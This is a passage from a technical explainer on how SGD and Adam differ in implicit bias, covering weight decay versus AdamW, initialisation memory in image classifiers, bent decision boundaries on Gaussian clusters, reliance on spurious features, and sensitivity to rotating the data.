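A hidden unit in a two-layer network behaves similarly on these two points. Suppose its weights start at (0.3, −0.5). SGD adds multiples of (2, 1) and might end at (2.3, 0.5), which preserves w₁ − 2w₂ = 1.3, the combination that determines the unit's response perpendicular to the data. Adam adds multiples of (1, 1) and might end at (2.3, 1.5). This preserves w₁ − w₂ = 0.8 but changes w₁ − 2w₂ from 1.3 to −0.7, so the unit's response perpendicular to the data changes.

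With more varied data, Adam usually preserves nothing of the initial weights. Suppose the training inputs fill the plane x₃ = x₁ + x₂ in three dimensions. Every gradient lies in this plane, and typical ones are (1, 1, 2), (2, −1, 1) and (1, −2, −1). SignGD turns these into (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), which all lie outside the plane and together span the whole space, so no linear combination of the weights is guaranteed to keep its initial value.

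### An early result on adaptive methods

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, described this difference for linear classifiers trained on squared error. SGD, momentum and several related methods stay in the training span if they start there, so they all reach the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Adaptive methods, including Adam and its predecessors AdaGrad and RMSProp, can leave the span.

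Their main lemma covers the special case where X sign(Xᵀy) = cy for some number c. Here X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and y is the list of labels. In this case, all three adaptive methods, started from zero, converge to a solution proportional to sign(Xᵀy). The proof shows by induction that the weights are proportional to sign(Xᵀy) at every step. If this holds up to some step, the gradients so far are all multiples of Xᵀy. Dividing each coordinate of the update by the accumulated size of its gradients then leaves a multiple of sign(Xᵀy), so the next weights are also proportional to sign(Xᵀy).

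The two points above satisfy the condition with c = 3, because Xᵀy is (4, 2), its signs are (1, 1), and weights of (1, 1) give scores of 3 and −3. On squared error, the adaptive methods converge to (1/3, 1/3) and gradient descent converges to (0.4, 0.2). Where a coordinate of Xᵀy is zero, Wilson and colleagues define 0/0 as 0, so the weight stays at zero, as with the black pixel.

They also constructed data on which the adaptive solution fails on ordinary new inputs. The first feature of each input equals its label, y, and the next two are always 1. Each training example also has unique features that are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. An example has one such feature if its label is +1 and five if it is −1. If there are more positive than negative examples, the adaptive methods give the label feature and the two constant features the same weight, 1/4, and fit the training set only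 by also using each example's unique features. A new input has none of the training examples' unique features, and its own have weight zero because they were zero throughout training. Its score is therefore (y + 2)/4, which is positive for both labels, so the classifier assigns every new input to the positive class.

SGD classifies the new inputs correctly. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, its solution has a weight of about 0.97 on the label feature and about 0.01 on each constant feature. The constant features are like pixels that are white in every image. They get little weight because the gradients from positive and negative examples nearly cancel on these features. Adam uses only the sign of the remaining gradient, however small it is.

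This example is deliberately extreme. Wilson and colleagues also compared the optimisers on four practical tasks (image classification, character-level language modelling and two kinds of sentence parsing). After equal tuning, SGD, with or without momentum, did better on new data than the adaptive methods. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, gave another explanation, attributing much of Adam's disadvantage on image data to the way L2 regularisation works inside Adam.

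### How Adam enlarges a faint gradient

In low-variance directions, SGD and Adam can differ greatly. Take the faintly noisy pixel, which varies by about 0.01 around black, and suppose that a hidden unit has output weight 0.1 and the network's output on an example is 5, with the correct sign. The gradient on the pixel's weight then has size

0.01 × 0.1 / (1 + e⁵) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁶.

With a step size of 0.1, SGD moves the weight by 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. If the gradient is steady, Adam with its default settings moves it by about 0.001 per step, roughly 1,500 times as far. For 784 inputs, the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.036, so Adam can move a weight that far in about 36 steps if the gradient stays steady.

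If the pixel's variation has nothing to do with the class, the weight drifts like a random walk. When successive gradients are independent, Adam's drift after T steps is about 0.001√T. It exceeds 0.036 after about 1,300 steps and reaches 0.28 after 78,200 steps, the length of the SGD run in the earlier weight-decay example. SGD would need about three billion such steps to drift by 0.036.

The training loss does little to limit Adam's drift, because a weight of 0.28 on a pixel that varies by 0.01 changes the unit's sum by only about 0.003 on the training images. On a new image where the pixel is fully bright, the same weight changes the sum by 0.28. In this case Adam has replaced the initial weight with a larger random one, so getting rid of the initial weights is not enough to make a network less sensitive away from the training data.

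The constant ε limits the effect late in training. If the network's output on the example rises from 5 to 12, the gradient on the faint pixel's weight falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than ε. A steady gradient of that size moves the weight by only 0.38α per step, while the weight of a pixel with value 1 still moves by 0.98α.

### L2 regularisation inside Adam, and AdamW

For plain SGD, adding an L2 penalty to the loss is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that this equivalence fails once SGD uses momentum. For Adam the difference is large, and largest for weights that do not affect the network's outputs on the training data.

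With an L2 penalty, the gradient that enters Adam is

g = (gradient of the loss) + λw.

The loss gradient is zero for the weight of a black pixel, so g = λw. Adam divides this gradient by its own typical size, so the weight moves towards zero by about the step size η at each step. The penalty strength λ cancels out as long as λ|w| is much larger than ε. At this rate, an initial weight of 0.036 would reach zero in 36 steps with η = 0.001. The weight shrinks more slowly as it nears zero, because v̂ still contains the larger gradients from earlier steps, but it gets close to zero long before an ordinary training run ends.

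A weight that the data do use shrinks much more slowly. If its loss gradients typically have size 0.01, Adam also divides the penalty by about 0.01, and with λ = 0.0001 the penalty removes only 0.001% of the weight per step. The unused weight loses about 3% in the first step. Loshchilov and Hutter objected to this unevenness because weights with large gradients get relatively little regularisation. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) finds a related effect later in training, where L2 inside Adam makes the length at which weight vectors settle depend on the size of their gradients.

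Loshchilov and Hutter proposed a variant called AdamW, which takes the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks all weights by the same factor in a separate operation. In their image experiments, it lowered test error by about 15% relative to Adam with L2. In the common form of the method, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it, the update is

w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλw.

AdamW multiplies an unused weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001, this factor is 1 − 10⁻⁷, so the weight shrinks by about 1% in 100,000 steps. Adam with an L2 penalty and the same η and λ would have removed nearly all of the weight within the first few hundred steps.

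The meaning of λ varies between versions of AdamW. Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm does not multiply the decay by the learning rate, so λ = 0.0001 shrinks the weight by that fraction at every step and leaves less than 0.01% of it after 100,000 steps. Language models are often trained with much stronger decay. The guide gives λ = 0.1 as typical, which with η = 0.001 in the common form also leaves less than 0.01% after 100,000 steps. Knowing only that a network was trained with AdamW is therefore not enough to determine whether the initial weights survived on unused inputs. We also need to know η, λ, the schedule, the number of steps and which version was used.

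For a tilted data line, L2 regularisation and AdamW's decay can lead to different boundaries. At any point where the gradient of the L2-penalised loss is zero, each first-layer weight vector wᵢ satisfies λwᵢ = −∂L/∂wᵢ, where L is the training loss without the penalty. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of training inputs, so wᵢ lies in their span. This holds for any optimiser that reaches such a point, including Adam.

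On the points (2, 1) and (−2, −1), signGD with an L2 penalty of λ = 0.0001 first raises both weights to about 2.7. By then the loss gradient on the second weight is smaller than the penalty's gradient, so that weight starts to fall while the first keeps rising. The minimum is at about (3.5, 1.7), which has the same 2 to 1 ratio as the gradient descent solution, so the boundary again runs perpendicular to the data line. AdamW instead shrinks both weights by the same factor and adds equal amounts to both, so they remain equal and the boundary is still 6.7 units away.

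The correction comes late because the loss gradients must first fall to the size of the penalty. If training stops before then, the network keeps most of the tilt that Adam produced.

### Test accuracy at different initialisation scales

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much the initialisation scale still matters in image classifiers at the end of training, in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and variance within each batch.

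They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_w/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit, and varied σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 in 25 steps. They combined these scales with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks. They trained each network for 300 epochs (passes through the training set), with a step size that started at 0.001 and gradually decreased. They used no data augmentation, such as random shifts or flips of the training images.

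Das and colleagues define initialisation memory as the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst scales, after averaging over seeds at each scale. They calculated it for each combination of optimiser and batch size. At batch size 128, it was 26.5 percentage points for SGD, 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon.

SGD's test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale. At batch size 16, the spread in test accuracy across scales was 22.8 points for SGD and 1.6 for Adam. Momentum reduced SGD's spread to 10.9 points at batch size 16 but barely reduced it at 128. Under SGD, networks that started with longer weight vectors also ended with longer ones, while under the other three optimisers the final lengths were much closer together.

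Weight decay does not explain the difference. Adam used none, and AdamW and Muon used λ = 0.0001. Training for 300 epochs at batch size 128 takes about 94,000 steps, and with the decreasing step size, this decay shrinks each weight by only about half a percent in total.

Adam's random drift is a more plausible cause. Over those 94,000 steps, independent gradients would move each weight by about 0.19. For a unit with 576 inputs (a 3 × 3 filter on 64 channels), the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.10 even at the largest scale, so the drift alone could be larger than they are.

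Longer training with SGD did not eliminate the spread. Das and colleagues trained for 5,000 epochs at a constant step size of 0.001, and the spread was still about 26 points at batch size 128 and 21.9 at batch size 16. This control used one seed and five scales, but the effect is far larger than the differences between seeds elsewhere in the study.

A better training recipe removed the spread. With a step size of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, data augmentation and 200 epochs, SGD reached 94.2% test accuracy at both σ_w = 0.1 and σ_w = 2.5 at batch size 128. Adam with augmentation reached 88.5% and 89.0%. Das and colleagues compared only these two extreme scales, not the ones in between. At batch size 16, the same SGD recipe was unstable, and some runs nearly diverged early on. Still, the experiment shows that the large spread comes from using SGD with a small step size and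 no decay, not from SGD in general.

### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and colleagues propose that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how quickly training forgets the initialisation. They use three sums over the training steps instead, which they call clocks:

- for the noise and finite step size of SGD, (1/b) Σ η²,
- for L2 regularisation, λ Σ η,
- for adaptive methods such as Adam, Σ η,

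where b is the batch size and η is the step size at each step.

The motivation comes from a model with only two weights, a and b̃, which multiplies its input by a·b̃. Many pairs of weights give the same product, and which pair training reaches depends on the imbalance D = a² − b̃². Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product. One step of gradient descent changes a by −ηgb̃ and b̃ by −ηga. When we square the new weights and subtract, the terms proportional to η cancel, and

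D becomes D(1 − η²g²).

With small steps the imbalance D hardly changes, so the network keeps roughly the imbalance it started with. L2 regularisation multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, which shrinks D at a rate proportional to ηλ. Adam scales the two gradients by different factors, p and q, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel. They change D by −2ηga·b̃(p − q), which is much larger than η²g²D when η is small.

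This change need not be towards zero. Das and colleagues trained the model to reach a product of 1 from starting weights of 1 and 6, where D = −35. Adam on the full data set moved D only to about −27 and then stalled, because the gradient vanishes once the product reaches 1. With small batches that pull the product towards different targets, the gradients never vanish, and D went to about zero under both Adam and SGD. Noise is therefore part of the reason Adam removes the effect of the initial weights, at least in this model.

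For SGD without momentum or decay, we can use the published settings to compare the clock with the measured spread. The values below ignore the gradual decrease in step size during the 300-epoch runs.

| Batch size | Step size | Epochs | SGD clock | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
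| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 469 | 4.5 |

The order is nearly right. The clock also explains why 5,000 epochs at a small step size achieved so little, since its sum depends on the square of the step size. The L2 clock fits too. At batch size 128 and a step size of 0.01, λ = 0.001 gave a clock value of 0.94 and left a spread of 17.4 points, while λ = 0.005 gave a value of 4.7 and left a spread of 0.9 points. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise the results, not as a theorem about deep networks.

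Only the L2 clock, λΣη, also applies to the frozen weights. Under SGD with weight decay, the part of a first-layer weight vector orthogonal to the span of the training inputs is multiplied by about e^(−λΣη), so 39% of it remains at a clock value of 0.94 and 1% at 4.7. This part doesn't depend on the SGD clock, and the weight of a pixel that is always black doesn't depend on Adam's clock.

Das and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test images, which vary in much the same directions as the training images, so their results are limited evidence about decision boundaries. They did not run adversarial attacks on the networks or measure the distance from the data to the boundary. A fully connected network could reach the same test accuracy at every initialisation scale even if the weights on unused inputs kept their initial values. Its boundary away from the data would then differ with the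 scale. The convolutional network in the study probably has few weights on unused inputs, because a 3 × 3 filter on colour images takes only 27 inputs, and small patches of natural images vary in all 27 dimensions, though much less in some than in others.

### Batch normalisation and the effective step size

Batch normalisation also complicates the study's comparison of the two optimisers, because a larger initialisation scale reduces SGD's effective step size much more than Adam's. If we multiply all the weights of a batch-normalised layer by c, the normalisation cancels the factor and the network computes the same function. The initialisation scale therefore hardly affects what such a network computes at the start, but it does affect how fast the network changes. With weights c times as large, the gradient is c times smaller, so an SGD step changes the weights by a fraction that is c² times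 smaller. Going from σ_w = 0.1 to σ_w = 2.5 divides SGD's effective step size by 625. Adam cancels the change in the gradient, so its effective step size falls only by a factor of 25.

Das and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of related work and regard it as an advantage, because the scale affects the optimiser's updates but only partly affects the network's output. They also replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs for each example separately, and added data augmentation. SGD's spread at batch size 128 was then 15.2 points, compared with 18.9 for batch normalisation with the same augmentation. But layer normalisation also cancels a common factor in a layer's weights, so this check does not separate the two explanations. None of their image experiments leaves out normalisation or adjusts the step size to compensate for the scale.

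If only the effective step size mattered, accuracy would depend only on the ratio η/σ_w². The results at different step sizes allow a rough check of this. At batch size 128 without decay, SGD reached 85.0% with σ_w = 0.1 and η = 0.001, and 84.8% with σ_w = 1 and η = 0.1, both of which give a ratio of 0.1. Across the other combinations, accuracy generally rises with the ratio, from 58.6% at 0.00016 to 75.6% at 0.01, 82.8% at 0.04 and 88.1% at 1, though some results depart from this order by about 3 points. At the highest ratio, 10, accuracy drops to 84.1%.

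At batch size 16, the pattern is just as clear for the two smaller step sizes but breaks down for η = 0.1. With that step size, σ_w = 1 gave 81.1%, while σ_w = 0.1 and η = 0.001 gave 88.1% at the same ratio. The networks trained with η = 0.1 reached only 90.8% training accuracy on average, so the step was probably too large for such small batches.

Much of SGD's 26.5-point spread may therefore come from training with too small an effective step size, rather than from anything in the initial function that survived training. The 5,000-epoch control rules out incomplete fitting as the cause, but very small steps may still lead to solutions that generalise worse, as the SGD clock would also predict. Telling the explanations apart would require varying σ_w while keeping η/σ_w² fixed for SGD and η/σ_w fixed for Adam.

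## Gaussian clusters: straight boundaries from gradient descent, bent ones from Adam

Vasudeva and colleagues compared decision boundaries directly, on data simple enough that they could plot the best possible boundary next to the ones that gradient descent and Adam learned.

The data lie in a plane. Class +1 forms two clusters, centred at (μ₁, μ) and (μ₁, −μ). Class −1 forms a single cluster centred at (−μ₃, 0), with as many points as the other two together. In the main theorems, each cluster is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in both coordinates. The parameter ω sets how far apart the classes are horizontally:

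μ₁ = (μ/2)(ω − 1/ω), μ₃ = (μ/2)(ω + 1/ω).

These values put all three centres at the same distance from the origin. With μ = 0.3, ω = 2 and σ = 0.1, one of the paper's settings, the centres are (0.225, 0.3), (0.225, −0.3) and (−0.375, 0).

The Bayes-optimal boundary is the one with the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on this distribution. Here it is the curve

ωx₁ + x₂ = −(σ²/μ) log(½(1 + e^(−2μx₂/σ²))).

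The boundary passes through the origin and, when the noise is small, is close to x₁ = −|x₂|/ω. This curve has two straight arms that lean towards the negative class and enclose it in a wedge. For ω = 2, each arm leans 27 degrees away from the vertical axis.

The classifier is the two-layer ReLU network from the background section, without bias terms. Its output weights are fixed at random to +1 or −1, so training changes only the hidden units' weights. For the theorems, Vasudeva and colleagues assume infinitely many training points and replace the logistic loss with the correlation loss, −yN(x). The gradient of this loss doesn't depend on the network's output, so it doesn't shrink when a point is on the correct side, and each hidden unit trains independently of the others.

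### Why gradient descent ignores the second coordinate

For a hidden unit with output weight u, a gradient descent step is proportional to u times the average of yx, where the average includes only points on which the unit is active. Since yx is x for the positive class and −x for the negative class, the negative cluster at (−0.375, 0) contributes about (0.375, 0). If u = +1, all three clusters push the unit's first weight up. The upper and lower clusters push its second weight in opposite directions, and cancel to the extent that the unit is active on both.

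A unit with u = +1 whose weight vector points 10 degrees above the horizontal axis is active on 99.7% of the upper cluster and 95.5% of the lower one. The vertical pushes almost cancel, so the step points only 1.8 degrees above the axis. The step points 16 degrees above the axis for a unit at 30 degrees, and 36 degrees for a unit at 45 degrees. Each step turns the unit a little closer to the horizontal.

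Vasudeva and colleagues prove that when ω is at least 2 and μ/σ is at least 0.8, gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, makes units with u = +1 converge to the direction (1, 0) and units with u = −1 to (−1, 0). The network's output then depends only on x₁ and has the same sign as x₁, so the boundary is the vertical axis.

### Why Adam's hidden units spread out

SignGD gives every weight a step of the same size. The unit at 10 degrees has a large horizontal push and a small vertical one, but both are positive, so signGD moves it by (η, η), at an angle of 45 degrees. Other units with u = +1 also move by (η, η) if they point above the axis, and by (η, −η) if they point below it. The small vertical push has little effect under gradient descent, but under signGD its sign determines whether the unit moves diagonally up or down.

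Units with u = −1 behave differently because their pushes are reversed. If such a unit points slightly upwards, the vertical push is downwards, and the next push is upwards. The second weight jitters around zero while the first keeps falling, so the unit's direction converges to (−1, 0).

In a wide network, about a quarter of the units end up along (1, 1), a quarter along (1, −1) and half along (−1, 0). The output is then proportional to

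max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 2 max(0, −x₁),

which is zero where 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. This boundary has two arms, like the optimal one, and each leans 18 degrees from the vertical.

The theorem for signGD requires μ/σ to be between 0.8 and 1.5, so it does not cover the example with μ/σ = 3. But Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network of 100 hidden units on that example with Adam itself (β₁ = β₂ = 0.9999), and the units converged to the same three directions. Adam's test accuracy was 0.55 percentage points higher than gradient descent's. This agrees with a direct calculation, in which the straight boundary misclassifies 0.62% of points and the bent one 0.07%.

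They also relaxed the theoretical assumptions by training on 5,000 points with the logistic loss and unequal noise in the two coordinates. Adam's boundary was again bent and gradient descent's nearly straight, but their accuracy differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. With batches of 50 points, Adam's boundary was less bent than with the full data set, but still more bent than SGD's.

A bent boundary isn't always more accurate than a straight one. The arms of SignGD's boundary lean 18 degrees whatever the value of ω, while the optimal arms get closer to vertical as ω grows. Vasudeva and colleagues state a theorem that, under certain conditions on the noise, the bent boundary has the lower error for every ω from 2 to 12. But the printed proof omits a normalising factor from the negative cluster's error. With equal noise in both coordinates, a corrected calculation supports the claim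 only up to an ω of about 6.

### A version with three points

To analyse Adam with β₁ and β₂ close to 1, Vasudeva and colleagues shrink each cluster to a single point. They can then follow every hidden unit from its small random starting weights. The theorem applies to values of ω between about 1.47 and 2.41. For ω = 2, it gives the following shares of hidden units:

| Final direction | Gradient descent | signGD | Adam |
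|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 0) | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| (0.6, ±0.8), towards a positive point | 15% | none | none |
| (1, ±1) | none | 30% | 15% |
| (s, ±1), with s between 0.72 and 1 | none | none | 15% |

The difference between gradient descent and signGD comes from units with u = +1 that start active on the negative point and on one of the positive points, say the upper one. The first gradient step for such a unit points 17 degrees above the horizontal. Gradient descent turns the unit to roughly that angle, where it is active on both positive points. The vertical pushes then cancel exactly, and the unit becomes horizontal. SignGD turns the same unit to 45 degrees, where it is inactive on the lower point, so nothing cancels the upward push.

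Adam also turns it to 45 degrees at first. But the first horizontal gradient is larger than the later ones, and Adam's running average of squared gradients retains it for a long time. This shortens the later horizontal steps, so s can be less than 1.

Gradient descent's boundary bends slightly in this version. The units' final directions and growth rates imply that its arms lean about 3 degrees, compared with about 13 for signGD and Adam and 27 for the optimum. Vasudeva and colleagues explain that the contrast is weaker than with Gaussian clusters because, with single points, more starting positions give signGD exactly horizontal gradients, and more keep a unit under gradient descent active on only one positive point.

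The theorems leave out several features of ordinary training. With the logistic loss, points on the correct side gradually lose influence, and each unit's gradient depends on what the other units have learned. Ordinary training also updates the output weights, and it may start from weights too large for the first few steps to override. The experiments with the logistic loss include that loss's effects, but like the theorems, they keep the output weights fixed and start from small weights.

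### Where the boundaries run beyond the clusters

In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c, so the output's sign stays the same along every ray from the origin. The boundary's arms therefore continue as straight lines forever, and a small difference in angle near the data becomes a large difference in position further out.

In the example with μ = 0.3 and ω = 2, the two learned boundaries are only 0.1 (one standard deviation of the noise) apart at the height of the upper cluster. Ten times higher, at x₂ = 3, gradient descent's boundary is still at x₁ = 0, but signGD's is at −1 and the optimal one is at about −1.5. Gradient descent therefore assigns the point (−0.5, 3) to class −1, while signGD assigns it to class +1. This point is 28 standard deviations from the nearest cluster centre. The optimal classifier also assigns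 it to class +1, but that result assumes the clusters are exactly normal so far out, which no realistic sample could confirm.

The shortest distance from a cluster centre to the decision boundary is 0.225 for gradient descent, 0.31 for signGD and about 0.33 for the optimal boundary. An attacker who can change both coordinates therefore needs a larger perturbation to fool the signGD network than the gradient descent network.

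If the attacker may change only the second coordinate, x₂, gradient descent gives the more robust classifier. Its boundary is vertical, so no change to x₂ alone crosses it. Under signGD, moving a point from the centre of the negative cluster up or down by 1.125 changes its predicted class. This sensitivity to x₂ seems reasonable here, because x₂ carries information about the class.

The boundary can also bend along a coordinate that carries no information. Suppose the inputs have a third coordinate of pure noise. By the gradient formula of Vasudeva and colleagues, each unit with u = +1 receives a small update that increases the size of its existing weight on this coordinate. Under gradient descent, that weight becomes negligible next to the unit's weight on the first coordinate. SignGD turns the small update into a full step, so the unit ends up with equally large weights on all three coordinates.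 The boundary then bends along the noise coordinate as it does along x₂, and moving the negative centre by 1.125 in that direction also changes its class. With infinite data, this happens however small the noise is.

This calculation is for signGD, but the experiments suggest the same for Adam. Adam's accuracy advantage was 0.29 points with eight faint noise coordinates added and 0.55 without them, under otherwise similar settings.

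### Simplicity bias and misleading features

The straight boundary that gradient descent learns is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest features that fit the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied this bias using artificial data in which some features separate the classes with a straight line and others require a more complicated boundary. According to Vasudeva and colleagues, networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple features even when these predicted the label no better than the complex ones, or slightly worse. The resulting classifiers had small margins even after training had converged. Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) had earlier described SGD more favourably, as first learning what a linear classifier could learn and later moving on to more complex features.

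The Gaussian clusters are a variation on the data of Shah and colleagues. Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity bias often helps a network do well on new data similar to its training data. But it hurts when the simple feature is spurious, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If Adam uses complex features more, it should do better in such cases, and Vasudeva and colleagues test this on several data sets.

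The first test used small MNIST images with a coloured patch in one corner. The patch was red on every 0 and green on every 1 and 2, and the network had to tell the 0s from the other digits. The test images had the colours swapped. A two-layer network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of them correctly, and one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. The SGD network gave the same answer as a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, which suggests that Adam's boundary was less linear.

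The Dominoes data set places a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit agrees with it in 95% of the training images. Vasudeva and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on this data with SGD and with Adam. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of digit and vehicle in the test images, was 0.8% for SGD and 14.2% for Adam. Guessing would give 50%, far above either result, so both networks mostly followed the digit.

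The networks had still learned something about the vehicles. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 0.0% for the SGD network and 0.2% for the Adam network. After the researchers retrained only the last layer on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label, accuracy rose to 71.0% and 84.7%, respectively. At that level of agreement, Adam therefore had almost no advantage before the retraining.

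The Dominoes comparison used a starting step size of 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. In experiments by Das and colleagues, SGD could generalise poorly at such a small step size, so part of the gap may come from the SGD settings.

Four standard benchmarks contain naturally occurring spurious features. In Waterbirds the feature is the background behind a bird, and in CelebA it is the gender of a person whose hair colour the network has to identify. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate, it is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the network has to label as toxic or not, it is the mention of a demographic group. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and averaged four runs. A preprint version of the paper gives these accuracies in percent:

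| Data set | SGD, average | Adam, average | SGD, worst group | Adam, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.7 | 86.3 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| CelebA | 93.7 | 94.1 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI | 80.2 | 81.8 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments | 73.0 | 83.7 | 43.7 | 69.6 |

On the two image benchmarks, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The differences on text are much larger, but on CivilComments SGD was also 10.7 points worse on average, which suggests it trained the network poorly in general. MultiNLI is better evidence, because the averages are close and the worst groups are 12.8 points apart.

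Tuning also favoured Adam in this version. Vasudeva and colleagues report trying two step sizes for Adam and one for SGD on every benchmark. For the image data, they also tried two strengths of weight decay for Adam and one for SGD. The conference version describes a sweep over step size, momentum and weight decay.

The last data set is artificial. Each input consists of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. Eight determine the label through a complicated rule, one is spurious but agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the other 41 are irrelevant. Here the researchers tuned the step size separately for each optimiser and compared three-layer networks at the same training loss. Test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. The training curves show that networks trained with either optimiser came to rely on the spurious number early, but those trained with Adam later stopped relying on it.

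The size of this gap depends on the starting weights. With three other initialisations, SGD reached 95.0% to 96.1% and Adam 97.3% to 98.1%. The first comparison thus exaggerates the optimiser's effect, though Adam was ahead every time. SGD's greater sensitivity to the starting weights matches what Das and colleagues found for image classifiers.

### What happens when the data rotate

In the Gaussian data, the two informative directions are the two input coordinates. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, tested whether Adam's bent boundary depends on this alignment. They used the same kind of clusters with ω = 4.83, μ = 1.15 and σ = 1, which places the centres at about (2.66, ±1.15) and (−2.90, 0). They then rotated the points around the origin by 5.6 degrees (π/32) or 45 degrees (π/4) and trained networks with 200 hidden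 units on 10,000 points.

Without rotation, Adam and signGD learned bent boundaries. After either rotation, both learned the straight line x₁ = −x₂.

Gradient descent's boundary rotates with the data, a property called equivariance. After the 45-degree rotation, it coincides with Adam's. After the 5.6-degree rotation, it is still at right angles to the axis of the data, while Adam's boundary is 39 degrees away from gradient descent's.

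On these clusters, that difference affects accuracy more than the bend does. By direct calculation, gradient descent's boundary misclassifies about 0.3% of points, and so does signGD's bent boundary on the unrotated data. The line x₁ = −x₂ misclassifies about 3% after the small rotation.

The change comes from the signs of the gradients. On unrotated data, gradient descent would push a unit with u = +1 and weights along (1, −1) strongly to the right and weakly downwards. For the clusters used by DePavia and colleagues, this step would point only about 3 degrees below the horizontal axis. SignGD turns it into (η, −η), so the unit keeps its direction. Rotating the data by 5.6 degrees anticlockwise also rotates the gradient descent step, which now points slightly above the horizontal. Both of its coordinates are then positive, so signGD moves the unit by (η, η). All units with u = +1 therefore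 end up along (1, 1), whether they started above or below the axis. Units with u = −1 end up along (−1, −1), and the boundary is the straight line between the two groups.

DePavia and colleagues prove that signGD learns this line for any rotation angle above 0 and up to 45 degrees, provided that the clusters meet a condition that gets stricter as the angle shrinks. At 5.6 degrees, ω must be more than 20, and the optimal boundary for such clusters leans less than 3 degrees and is almost straight. The theorem is therefore of little use for small rotations of data that need a clearly bent boundary. For the clusters with ω = 4.83, whose optimal boundary leans 12 degrees, the evidence comes from the experiment. The result held for these clusters when the researchers added bias terms and trained the output weights too, although they kept the correlation loss.

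Some data sets are less sensitive to rotation. In the earlier example with ω = 2 and μ/σ = 3, the second coordinate is much more informative relative to the first. After a rotation of 5.6 degrees, the step for a unit along (1, −1) still points about 37 degrees below the horizontal. SignGD would keep moving the unit by (η, −η), and the boundary would stay bent. A small rotation straightens the boundary only when the push towards the second feature is much weaker than the push towards the first, which is also when signGD changes gradient descent's behaviour the most.

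### Choosing the coordinates from the gradients

If the result depends on the coordinates, one remedy is to let the data choose them. DePavia and colleagues use a method called EGOP reparameterisation, after the expected gradient outer product. Before training, they draw many random settings of the network's weights θ and calculate the gradient of the loss L at each. They then average the products of each gradient with itself:

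EGOP = E[∇L(θ) ∇L(θ)ᵀ].

The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, ordered by how strongly the loss tends to change along them. Adam then trains the network in coordinates that run along these eigenvectors instead of along the individual weights. When the data rotate, the eigenvectors rotate with them, so the training problem is the same in the new coordinates. DePavia and colleagues prove that any deterministic gradient-based method becomes equivariant in this way, as long as the random initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. They extend the analysis to Shampoo and SOAP, two optimisers that also adapt their coordinates to the gradients.

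The method restored the bent boundary at every rotation angle tested, and the boundary turned with the data. However, the method needed a stability constant of ε = 3, far larger than the usual 10⁻⁸. In ordinary coordinates, such a large ε made Adam's boundary nearly straight even on unrotated data. The gradient on a single hidden unit was only about 1.3, so with ε = 3 Adam's steps were roughly proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

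The method is also expensive in its plain form. A network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries.

Together, the theorem of Vasudeva and colleagues and the rotation experiments support the claim that Adam learns a richer boundary than gradient descent when the features it needs line up with separate input coordinates, and that it can lose this advantage when they don't. The artificial data with 50 inputs meet this condition, because the spurious feature is a single input and the correct rule uses eight others. Rotating those inputs with a random matrix and retraining would directly test whether Adam's advantage there depends on the alignment.

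In photographs, neither a bird nor its background corresponds to particular pixels, and a convolutional network applies the same filter weights across the whole image. So the explanation for the Gaussian clusters doesn't directly apply to Dominoes or Waterbirds, even where Adam did better.

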